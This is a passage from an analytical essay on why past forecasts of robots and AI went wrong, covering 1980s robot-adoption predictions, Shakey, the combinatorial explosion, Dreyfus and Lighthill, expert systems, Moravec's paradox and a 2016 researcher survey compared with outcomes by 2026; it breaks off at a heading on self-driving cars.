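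The National Bureau of Standards and the Robot Institute of America, a trade association, ran a smaller Delphi survey in July 1977. The 31 participants were researchers, robot makers and users, and unlike RAND's panel, they met to discuss their answers between rounds. On average, they expected the United States to ship 1,300 robots in 1980, 3,300 in 1985 and 12,200 in 1990. They were much less sure about the 1990 figure, for which the middle half of the answers ran from 5,000 to 20,000. At the 1979 workshop, a similar group expected sales of about $780 million in 1990.

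In 1982, Donald Smith and Richard Wilson published a third Delphi survey for the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers. They asked 36 to 60 participants, mostly from companies that used robots, more than 200 questions over three rounds. Hunt and Hunt estimated from the answers that annual sales would reach about 33,000 robots by 1990 or 1991.

Ayres and Miller, at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed companies that used robots, and 16 companies estimated what share of the work in 32 occupations robots could do. From these estimates, Ayres and Miller calculated that the robots then on sale could theoretically replace about 1 million of the 8 million machine operators in manufacturing, and that robots with simple sight or touch could replace 3 million. They said this would take at least twenty years, and thought it “conceivable” that robots would replace almost all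 the operators by 2025.

Their figures described what was technically possible, but others published similar or larger numbers with much earlier dates. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little estimated, in a figure cited at a congressional hearing, that up to 4 million jobs would be lost by 1990. Hunt and Hunt collected several more forecasts. One writer expected robots and foreign competition to displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, many of them before 1990. Two others expected 1.5 million robot technicians by that year, and *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be building robots.

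Hunt and Hunt thought these numbers absurd, because even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots. For their own forecast, they estimated how many robots the car industry and the rest of manufacturing would use for each kind of task, under slow and fast economic growth. They concluded that there would be 50,000 to 100,000 robots in 1990, which would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs and create 32,000 to 64,000.

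### The score

The United States had 37,000 industrial robots in September 1991, according to *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The number at the end of 1990 was probably a little lower. The table compares the 1991 count with the forecasts that Hunt and Hunt collected and with their own.

| Forecaster | Basis | US robots in 1990 | Forecast divided by 37,000 |
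|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | Estimates by industry and task | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Robot Institute of America | Trade association survey | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | Analyst's sales forecast | About 94,500 | 2.6 |
| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | Analyst's sales forecast | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| Smith and Wilson | Delphi survey | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Joseph Engelberger, Unimation | Steady growth in sales | 150,000 | 4.1 |

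Even the lowest forecast was about a third too high, and Hunt and Hunt had called 50,000 a minimum. The counts are uncertain. In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* that data on robots came only from trade associations, whose own staff questioned the data. But the 1991 count would have to be too low by a factor of two or more for most of these forecasts to have been right.

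A small error in the growth rate is enough to produce a large error in the total. Hunt and Hunt put the US stock at 6,800 to 7,000 robots at the end of 1982, and Engelberger expected growth of about 35% a year. Starting from the lower figure, eight years of such growth gives

6,800 × 1.35⁸ ≈ 75,000 robots,

which is twice the real number. At 30% a year the answer is about 55,500, and at 40% it is about 100,400. The actual growth rate needed to reach 37,000 in those eight years was about 24%. A forecaster who was wrong by 11 percentage points a year was therefore wrong by a factor of two at the end.

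The job forecasts were much less accurate. Hunt and Hunt had assumed that each robot would replace about two workers, and at that rate 37,000 robots would have replaced about 74,000. Each robot would have had to replace about 108 workers to eliminate 4 million jobs. Manufacturing employment rose slightly, from about 18.8 million in 1982 to 19.1 million in 1990, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count at the time.

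Total employment is an imperfect test because 1982 was a recession year and growing sales can hide the jobs that machines eliminate. Hunt and Hunt calculated that ordinary productivity growth of 2.1% a year would eliminate 4.6 million manufacturing jobs between 1978 and 1990 if output stayed the same. Even if the Arthur D. Little figure had been correct for the number of tasks that machines took over, 4 million people would not necessarily have been out of work.

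The forecast of 800,000 robot builders was wrong by a factor of about 600. The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* counted 1,345 employees in the industry in 1989. The automatic factory did not arrive on time either. In 1981, a year after Merchant's experts had expected software to automate every step of making a part, only 3% to 4% of metal-cutting machines in the United States could take numerical instructions. American factories still employed millions of production workers in 2025, despite the idea that robots might replace almost all machine operators by then.

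Robot makers' forecasts were badly wrong even five years ahead. For *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, a report for the US International Trade Commission, Hogge and Cutchin (1983) surveyed US producers, who expected to make 22,000 robots in 1988. In the third quarter of 1989, American customers ordered 672 robots, a rate of about 2,700 a year, and many of those were made abroad. The comparison is inexact because the producers' forecast included cheap educational robots, but these could hardly explain such a gap. Expecting demand that never came, the producers had also raised their capacity from 1,264 robots a year in 1979 to 6,827 in 1983, when they used less than half of it.

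### Why factories bought so few

Forecasters could easily overestimate how many workers robots would soon replace by counting everyone who did a job a robot could do, such as welding or loading a machine. For a robot to be practical in a factory, the parts also had to arrive in the right position, and the robot had to work with the existing machines and run for long enough without breaking down. It had to cost less than the workers it replaced, and the company needed the money to buy it. If each of these five conditions held in 70% of suitable factories, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Real conditions are not independent, since a rich company can more easily pay for better fixtures, but a forecast that considers only the first few will still be too high.

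The robot was often less than half the cost of an installation. Hunt and Hunt cite a 1982 study for the Department of Transportation by William Tanner and William Adolfson, who priced a typical robot for loading a machine at $55,000 and the complete installation at $125,000. The rest covered conveyors, tooling, controls, safety rails, training and lost production while the staff got the robot working. In a welding system with twelve robots, the robots accounted for $850,000 of the $2.5 million total. Cheaper robots would therefore not have reduced the total very much.

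Companies also required a quick return. Smith and Wilson's participants said that a robot had to pay for itself in two or three years. To pay for itself in two years, a $125,000 installation had to save $62,500 a year, compared with the $27,500 a year needed to recover the price of the robot alone.

Reliability became a bigger problem as companies put more robots on the same line. Ayres and Miller gave 400 hours as the average time between failures for robots on sale in 1980. A robot working two eight-hour shifts a day would therefore break down about every 25 working days. If twelve such robots worked on a line that stopped whenever one of them failed, the line would stop about every 33 hours of operation, or every two days. Assembly robots would need to be even more reliable, because they would have to fit together eight to sixteen parts without a mistake for perhaps 14 hours a day.

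Most robots also had to fit into old factories. Hogge and Cutchin found that companies were connecting over 90% of new robots to equipment 10 to 20 years old. Industrial engineers, who usually had to justify robot purchases, rated specialized automatic machinery above robots as a way to raise productivity. Trained staff were scarce too. One company advertised for an engineer with robotics experience and received only one application from someone who had any.

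Japan had 176,000 robots in 1991, almost five times as many as the United States, partly because of labor costs. The Commerce Department argued that Japan, Sweden and West Germany had developed robots because they lacked workers, while American manufacturers could hire unskilled and semi-skilled workers for less than a robot cost. It added that early American robots were often too complicated and that people expected unrealistically high productivity gains from them. The same technology was available in all these countries, so a forecast based only on what robots could do would have missed the difference in how many each country used.

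### General Motors' plan for 14,000 robots

GM had more experience with robots than almost any other company, and made one of the most ambitious plans. It had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 5,000 by 1985 and 14,000 by 1990, which required average growth of 47% a year over the decade. Nearly half of its robots in 1980 were welders, but by 1990 it wanted 5,000 robots for assembly, 4,000 for loading machines and only 2,700 for welding. GM was therefore counting on assembly robots, which hardly worked yet, and it planned to install almost two thirds of the total after 1985.

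The plan started well, and by April 1982 GM had 1,758 robots in its plants, though not all were running. That year it formed GMFanuc, a joint venture with the Japanese company Fanuc that became the largest seller of robots in the United States. GMFanuc then lost $90 million in orders from car makers, which, according to its president, blamed slow sales and a shortage of money. GMFanuc's own sales fell to a low of $103 million in 1987.

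GM almost certainly missed its target. The plan called for 2,000 new robots a year between 1988 and 1990, which would have been about three quarters of all the robots ordered in the country at the rate of orders in the third quarter of 1989.

The car industry as a whole may have come closer to Hunt and Hunt's forecast of 15,000 to 25,000 robots in 1990. Hogge and Cutchin put its share of installed robots at 50% to 60% in 1983. If that share was the same in 1991, the industry had about 18,500 to 22,000 robots, and all other manufacturers had about 15,000 to 18,500, around half the minimum that Hunt and Hunt had forecast for them. However, Hunt and Hunt thought that car makers bought only about a quarter of new robots. If Hogge and Cutchin were right, the main mistake was to expect other industries to follow the car makers quickly. Car bodies are large and nearly identical, and they arrive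 one after another in the same position, unlike most factory products.

### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Economists often describe the spread of a new technology with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. If N₀ is the number of robots at the start, the number after t years is

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀) / N₀) × e^(−rt)).

K is the largest number of robots that factories will ever use under present conditions, and r is the growth rate when the number in use, N, is far below K. The stock grows at a rate of r × (1 − N/K). While N is small compared with K, the part in brackets is close to 1, so the growth rate is almost exactly r whatever K is. Early data can therefore give a good estimate of r but almost no information about K.

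The table shows two logistic curves that pass through 6,800 robots at the end of 1982. Both have r = 0.30, which means they grow about 35% a year when far below the ceiling.

| Ceiling | End of 1978 | End of 1982 | End of 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2,260 | 6,800 | 31,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,060 | 6,800 | 70,200 |

The two ceilings differ by a factor of twenty, but in 1978 the curves are only 200 robots apart, a difference too small for anyone to have measured. Ayres and Miller collected counts of 2,000 robots for the end of 1976 and 2,400 for 1977, both from one technology assessment, but only 1,600 for 1978, from another source. Someone in 1982 could not have told from figures like these which curve the country was on, although one led to less than half as many robots as the other by 1990.

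The ceiling on robot use can also change. American factories had some 158,000 robots by early 2006, according to Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*, well above the limit of about 50,000 that the slowdown of the late 1980s might have suggested. They therefore reached Smith and Wilson's figure for 1990 about fifteen years late. The ceiling depends on wages, prices and what robots can do, so robots that learn could raise it again.

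### The forecasts that were about right

The participants in the 1977 workshop forecast the robot market accurately three years ahead and reasonably well eight years ahead, but their forecast for thirteen years ahead was more than twice too high. They expected 1,300 robots to be shipped in 1980, and Conigliaro later estimated sales at 1,450. They expected sales of $214 million in 1985, and American producers had already shipped $225.5 million worth in 1984. They forecast 12,200 robots for 1990, but the actual number was perhaps 5,000, judging by orders of 1,236 in the third quarter.

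One workshop participant objected that all past estimates of how fast robots were coming "have been far too high and I believe they still are." The participant's reason was that the economics of robots were not changing fast enough. This was the best forecast of the workshop, although it did not include a number.

Hunt and Hunt were right that robots would not cause mass unemployment by 1990 and that change would be gradual. They could have forecast the number of robots better by using two comparisons in their own book. The stock of computers in the United States had grown by about 25% a year since 1961, and the stock of numerically controlled machine tools by about 15% a year since 1965. Starting from 6,800 robots, growth at these rates would give about 40,500 and 20,800 in 1990, and the real number lay between them. Hunt and Hunt used the comparisons to argue against wilder forecasts, but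 still assumed that the number of robots would grow by 30% to 40% a year. They had good reasons to expect robots to spread more slowly than computers, which were useful in almost every business and did not require a company to rebuild its production line.

The number of robots worldwide kept growing for decades after 1990, though unevenly. Hogge and Cutchin counted about 50,000 outside the Communist countries in 1982. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* put the number in operation at 720,000 at the end of 1998, only 3% more than a year earlier, and revised its sales forecasts downward. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported on September 24, 2026 that factories had installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The number in operation rose by 9% to a record 5 million.

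## Generalizing from successful demonstrations

Forecasters of the automated factory mostly overestimated how many companies would buy machines that already worked. The AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s made the more basic mistake of assuming that the methods their programs used to solve small problems would also solve large ones, given more rules and faster computers.

Chess encouraged the young researchers. According to a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, they saw great chess playing as a way into the core of human thought. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that what researchers learned from building chess programs applied only to similar board games.

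### Shakey's prepared rooms

The robot Shakey succeeded, but its success was weak evidence that anything larger would work. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) began the project in 1966 to develop a machine that could function “independently in realistic environments”. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the team's reports on the second and better version, which they completed in 1971.

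Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels. It carried a television camera, an optical range finder, and touch sensors around its edge to detect collisions. It sent its pictures by radio to a large computer, which turned each one into a grid of at most 240 by 240 points in 32 shades of gray and tried to locate the objects in it.

The computer stored a description of the robot's surroundings as a list of logical statements. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which at(robot, 6.2, 10) is the robot's position in feet, inroom(o1, r2) puts an object in room 2, and doorstatus(d1, open) means that door 1 is open.

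A program called STRIPS did the planning. For each action, it had a list of preconditions, a list of statements to delete afterward and a list of statements to add. Before going through a door, for example, the robot had to be next to it, and nothing could be blocking it. Afterward, STRIPS deleted the statement that the robot was in the first room and added a statement that it was in the second. To make a plan, STRIPS compared the goal with the statements describing the current situation and chose an action that would reduce the difference. It then treated any unmet preconditions of that action as new goals.

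The team planned a demanding test in which an operator would type an instruction in English to block a certain doorway with a box. STRIPS would produce a five-step plan that took Shakey through two doors to the right room. The researchers would then put another box in front of the second door without adding it to Shakey's description of its surroundings. PLANEX, a program that monitored each step, would find the way blocked and choose a route through a different room. Feigenbaum said in 2015 that most robots in laboratories and companies still lacked such abilities.

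Shakey worked only in about six specially prepared rooms. The team furnished them with large blocks and wedges, and painted each surface of these objects a uniform red, gray or white. They had first used black for contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range finder. They chose floor tiles without visible markings, added dark baseboards, and used even overhead lighting that left almost no shadows. They called this environment “real, but contrived” and described their first step toward general vision as “very small indeed”.

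Each of these preparations removed a problem that the robot would have met in an ordinary office. STRIPS could in principle plan for any building, but it needed a correct list of statements about the building, and Shakey's vision could supply one only in these rooms. In 1966 the team had decided not to do much research on vision because they thought existing methods were more than adequate. According to Kuipers and colleagues, the team then found that very little was available and had to develop their own methods.

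Even in the prepared rooms, Shakey was slow and unreliable. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that on a very good day it could make and carry out a plan over several hours. Feigenbaum estimated that it probably traveled less than a kilometer in total. By November 2014, 42 years after the Shakey project ended, three robots at Carnegie Mellon had traveled 1,000 kilometers in the university's corridors. But most route-finding programs for maps still use variants of A*, a method the Shakey team invented for finding the shortest path.

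### The arithmetic of search

Perfect vision would not have been enough, because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. If a program has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead, it faces

b × b × … × b = b^d

possible sequences. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves on average. Ten half-moves, or five turns for each player, therefore give 35¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵ sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about 87 years.

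A faster computer helps a chess program surprisingly little. Looking one half-move further ahead takes 35 times as much work, so a computer ten times faster can look only log 10 / log 35 ≈ 0.65 of a half-move further.

Checkers is much easier than chess. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves, which gives about 280 million sequences of ten half-moves. The same computer could check them all in under five minutes. Success at checkers was therefore poor evidence that the same method would soon work for chess, although both are board games with exact rules.

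Programmers found ways to avoid most of the search. Suppose a chess program has already found a move that keeps the game even. It then examines a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins the queen for nothing, so it can reject that move without looking at any other replies. This method, alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth. If the program examines the best moves first, it has to evaluate only about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million, final positions instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁵. A computer ten times faster can then search about 1.3 half-moves deeper. Programs can also ignore moves that look implausible, at the risk of missing a good one.

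Better judgment of positions reduced the search further. A program that stops searching after ten half-moves has to estimate who is winning, and early chess programs did this with hand-written formulas based on factors such as the number of pieces left. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind announced in 2017, used a neural network that had learned to judge positions and suggest promising moves by playing against itself. It beat a leading conventional program while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. Chess still had the same number of possible sequences of moves, but programs could play extremely well while checking only a tiny fraction of them.

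### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, argued that AI had more fundamental problems than slow computers. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three, he found quick success on simple tasks, followed by confident predictions and then very little progress.

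His best evidence came from the researchers' own statements. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" to get from existing programs to one that proved an important theorem. Their chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. That year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 and that hardly any expert would dispute this, but machines were not doing so by then.

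Machine translation was the most expensive case, and five US government agencies spent about $16 million on it in ten years. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who explained that researchers had solved many problems in the first year and thought a working system was near, but had solved only the easiest ones. If they had solved 90 problems out of 100, and each of the other ten needed fifty times as much work as one of the 90, they would have done only 90/590, or 15%, of the work. In 1966 an official committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to, and the government canceled funding for the research.

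Bar-Hillel also coined the term “first-step fallacy”, which Dreyfus made famous. The fallacy is to assume that success on a simple case is the first step on a continuous path to the general one. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's complaint that people who believe this count any improvement as progress, “no matter how trivial”. In 1965 Dreyfus compared them to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon.

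Dreyfus had a theory about why the path was not continuous. A chess player Simon had studied began by noticing that a rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus thought the player had taken in the whole board without checking every piece. He argued similarly that the meaning of each word in a language depends on its context and also helps determine it, so a program that had to settle the meanings one at a time would face a circular problem.

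He concluded that digital computers could do rote tasks and simple formal ones, such as tic-tac-toe and checkers, and would make limited progress on complex formal ones, such as chess. Computers could not handle everyday situations and language, where nobody can state all the relevant facts in advance. He thought that AI was already near this limit, and that getting past it would require an entirely different kind of machine. He recommended that people and computers work together for the time being.

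Papert replied that Dreyfus repeatedly treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work, and that he drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s without considering what machines a thousand or a million times larger could do. Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus answered that when he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, he was describing the situation in 1965, not making a prediction. But he had used that description as evidence that computers were near a limit, and Greenblatt's program went past that limit within two years.

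Papert was less convincing when he denied that the field was stuck. He argued that researchers had moved from building whole systems to specialized technical problems, as aircraft engineers had, and that this was a sign of maturity. But a stalled field could also have many specialized technical problems.

Muehlhauser read the 1965 paper expecting to dislike it, but found that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the time, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers hardly responded, and often misrepresented Dreyfus when they did. Armstrong, Sotala and their colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reach a similar verdict in *AI prediction case study 2*, but fault Dreyfus for taking his conclusions to extremes. They also think people in 1965 had good reasons to doubt him, since he was an outsider who contradicted the experts.

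Later systems disproved the claim about digital computers. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks had overtaken people in all of Dreyfus's four fields except problem solving. Two years later the AI100 panel found that AI was transforming mathematics, so even that exception looks out of date. These systems run on digital computers, but no one wrote out their knowledge as rules. Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms were strongest against symbolic AI, and most of the systems that proved him wrong were neural networks.

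### Lighthill's objection

James Lighthill's 1973 report to the British research council made a similar argument and had a much larger practical effect. Lighthill wrote that AI had not achieved the major impact its founders had promised, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion above all. He thought the programs that did well owed their success to the detailed human knowledge built into them. He judged that even the best chess programs played only as well as experienced club amateurs.

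The council published several replies with the report, and the two sides debated on BBC television. Donald Michie, who led the work at Edinburgh, defended research on general-purpose robots. His group had built Freddy, which could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them. McCarthy objected that Lighthill's division between automation and brain research left no place for AI's main scientific subject, the study of problem solving in general, regardless of how brains do it or what industry might use it for.

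McCarthy had a good answer to Lighthill's classification. Freddy was a weaker answer to Lighthill's argument about scale, because it was another demonstration with a few familiar objects. But that argument also had a gap, because if detailed knowledge made programs work, researchers could reduce the combinatorial explosion by supplying more knowledge. Within a few years they were doing so.

The British funding cuts that followed are poor evidence that Lighthill was right, because the council had wanted a reason to cut Edinburgh's funding from the start. The government restored the funding in the early 1980s, after a committee under John Alvey recommended a large program of computing research.

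### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Expert systems seemed to solve the problem of search, because a program with enough of a specialist's rules had only a few sensible choices at each step. The best-known commercial example was R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980 to check customers' orders and work out which parts each computer needed. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

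R1 worked well, but its success did not show how much work it would take to keep its rules up to date. Digital kept bringing out new products, and each one could make old rules wrong. After seven years R1 had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or more than 12 every working day. Rules could also interfere with each other, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. In most pairs the two rules did not affect each other, but the programmers had to work out which ones did. A prototype with a hundred rules has only 4,950 pairs, so one person can often understand the whole program.

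Companies also wrongly treated R1 as typical. By 1988 DuPont was using 100 expert systems, which saved an estimated $10 million a year in total. That is $100,000 per system, or 1/400 of what R1 saved. The two companies may have counted savings differently, but hardly by a factor of 400. R1 handled a task with clear rules, where mistakes were expensive, at a company that sold thousands of complicated machines. Few other tasks had all these advantages, so most expert systems could not save nearly enough to pay for a team like R1's.

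The Japanese government made the most ambitious attempt to use the approach. In 1981 it announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would reason with large collections of knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. Researchers planned to build special machines with many processors to draw logical conclusions quickly. The plan alarmed other governments and companies. Britain responded with the Alvey program, and American companies formed a research consortium.

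The project cost about $400 million and ended in the early 1990s. Its researchers built working parallel machines, but by then ordinary computers had become so fast that few customers wanted special ones. The project also had not produced general translation or conversation. Speed was not enough, partly because the possibilities multiply at each step of a search. If ten rules could apply at each step, a machine a thousand times faster could search only three steps further. Faster hardware also could not supply the everyday knowledge that nobody had written down.

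Some of the clearest warnings came from people who remembered the 1960s. In 1982 Patrick Winston worried that a fad would create “romantic expectations” and then great disappointment, as had happened before. An article in *Fortune* that year said AI had often fallen for the first-step fallacy. Two years later Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, told the magazine that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. When Drew McDermott described his “AI winter” in 1984, he said AI researchers who had been around more than about four years felt a “deep unease”, and he called on the field to discipline itself and educate the public. They could not say when the market would fall, but they correctly saw that sales were growing much faster than the technology was improving.

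### Performance and competence

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks explained why people so often overrate a demonstration. If a person tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby could play. That assumption is nearly always right about a person, but in 2017 a program could label the photo correctly and be unable to answer either question. Brooks called the ability to do the specific task "performance" and the wider ability "competence".

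The distinction fits the earlier systems well. R1 could not have configured a kitchen, although a person who had mastered Digital's catalog could have learned to. Brooks noted that a human player could handle a small change in a game's rules, but Deep Blue could not, and neither could AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

Brooks's argument fits the general-purpose language models of 2026 much less well. One of these models can label the photo, answer all of his questions about it, translate the answers, and write a program to draw a Frisbee's path. Because the same model does all these tasks, success at one is better evidence of success at related ones than it was for any system Brooks discussed. He was right about the systems of 2017, and he wisely did not predict how long his example would hold.

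A forecaster still can't assume that a model has all the abilities of a person who gets the same result. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (January 2026) points out that AI systems can do better on complex problems than on simple ones, which would be very unusual in a person. Someone who sees a model solve a hard problem therefore has less reason to expect it to solve an easy one than if a person had done the same. The paper also describes AI agents as excellent at specific tasks but unable to match the range of problems that people can solve. For work done entirely on a computer, that description is already too pessimistic about the best models.

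Mitchell's 2021 paper listed three systems that people had called first steps to something greater: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Deep Blue and Watson did not lead to general AI. GPT-3 led directly to much broader models, so those who called it a step toward general intelligence were closer to the truth. There was already some evidence of this in 2020. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could also translate, do simple arithmetic and write short pieces of code.

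## Misjudging which tasks are hard

Forecasters have often predicted which task a machine will manage next by how hard people find each one. The RAND panel of 1964 expected robots to do housework slightly before a machine could score well on an IQ test. But machines could take such tests first, and in late 2026 household robots do only a few chores.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec described this mistake in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard or impossible to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old.

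Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he tried to get a computer to judge depth from pairs of pictures, and found that a mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only a few theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to develop the parts of the brain that control sight and movement, so people see and move well without noticing the effort. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find mathematics hard because it is new to the species, even though it may need little computation.

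*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a forum post, points out that Moravec was comparing the amount of computation needed for reasoning and for perception. Many people now interpret the paradox more broadly, to mean that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for computers and vice versa. His essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, gives counterexamples. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices is hard for both. AI researchers seldom discuss such tasks, because they find the easy ones uninteresting and few expect to succeed at the hard ones. They do discuss soccer, which is easy for people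 and hard for robots, and web search, which is hard for people and easy for computers. Anyone who looks only at the tasks researchers find interesting will therefore see a paradox.

Narayanan is right to object to the broad version of Moravec's claim, which covers every possible task. His objection is weaker against Moravec's original comparison, which covered only reasoning and perception. Engineers worked hard on both chess programs and robots that could cross a cluttered room, and the robots took decades longer.

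### Data, practice and mistakes

Another possible explanation, besides evolution, is that people cannot say exactly how they recognize a face or catch a slipping glass, so programmers could not write these skills down as rules. Machine learning gets around this by using examples, but the examples have to be available. Developers can train language models on the trillions of words people have put online for other purposes, but nobody has kept a similar record of the forces in a hand as it ties a shoelace.

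Robotics companies have to create such records themselves, often by having people steer robots through a task. According to *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), the company Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data per task for most of the household tasks in one set of demonstrations, on top of its general training.

A program can also learn by trial and error, but physical trials are slow. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo played about 100 million games against itself. A robot that folded a garment every 25 seconds, day and night, would need 79 years to make 100 million attempts. A thousand robots could do it in a month, but they would wear out, and someone would have to unfold the clothes after each attempt. Simulated practice works well for a body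 running on hard ground, which is fairly easy to model, but less well for cloth, which can crumple in countless ways.

Physical mistakes also tend to be more serious. A person can delete a wrong word in a second but cannot undo a broken glass. Even minor mistakes add up over a long job. *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the robotics company XYZ cut its robot's clothes-folding time from about 50 seconds to 25, with a 96% success rate. If each garment in a load of 30 independently has a 96% chance of success, the robot will fold the whole load without a failure only 29% of the time (0.96³⁰).

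Running is a useful test of these explanations. Animals have run for hundreds of millions of years, so if Moravec's explanation is right, running should be among the hardest skills for a machine. If ease of practice matters more, robots should learn to run long before they can fold laundry.

### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, with at least 24 answering about each. The table compares eight of the median forecasts with what had happened by late 2026. The dates for programming, question answering and essay writing come from Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*.

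| Task | Median forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store worker | 2022 | Not clearly met |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2021 |
| Assemble any Lego set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | No known success |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2023 |
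| Give good answers to factual questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2028 | Met in effect in April 2026 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Largely met in 2026 |

The largest errors were in mathematics. In November 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90, so the survey's forecast for the Putnam was about 25 years too late. Its forecast for proving publishable theorems is harder to judge. AI systems now prove many such theorems, but the survey's definition also required them to come up with the theorems, and people still choose most of the problems.

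The running forecast looked too optimistic until recently. The winner of a 2025 half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing* (2026). A year later, a robot made by the phone company Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. It steered itself, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026), and a remote-controlled robot of the same type was even faster. At the winner's average pace, 5 kilometers takes just under 12 minutes, and no person has run that distance in under 12 and a half.

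No robot is known to have passed the Lego test. Alexander judged in 2023 that none had, and in February 2026 Rivière and Denain still considered IKEA furniture assembly to be at an early stage of research. The best robot they found could position one kind of plank while a person put in the screws.

Alexander thought the 2016 forecasts were "just right" overall, because by his count AI had managed six tasks earlier than expected and six later. He used the answers to only one version of each question, which gave a forecast of 2023 for the history essay, the same year he thought AI had managed it. Grace and colleagues combined the answers to two versions and got 2026.

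The researchers predicted the order in which the tasks would be achieved much less accurately than the average date. Eight tasks make 28 pairs, and all but one have a clear order. The exception is laundry and Lego, since neither has clearly been achieved. The researchers put 14 of the other 27 pairs in the right order, about as many as expected by chance.

Later surveys had the same problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019 small groups of researchers gave AI a median 55% chance of folding laundry within ten years and a 50% chance of translating at human level. Alexander compared the order in which researchers expected tasks to arrive, in a 2022 repeat of the survey, with the order in which they did arrive, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2.

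### Self-driving cars

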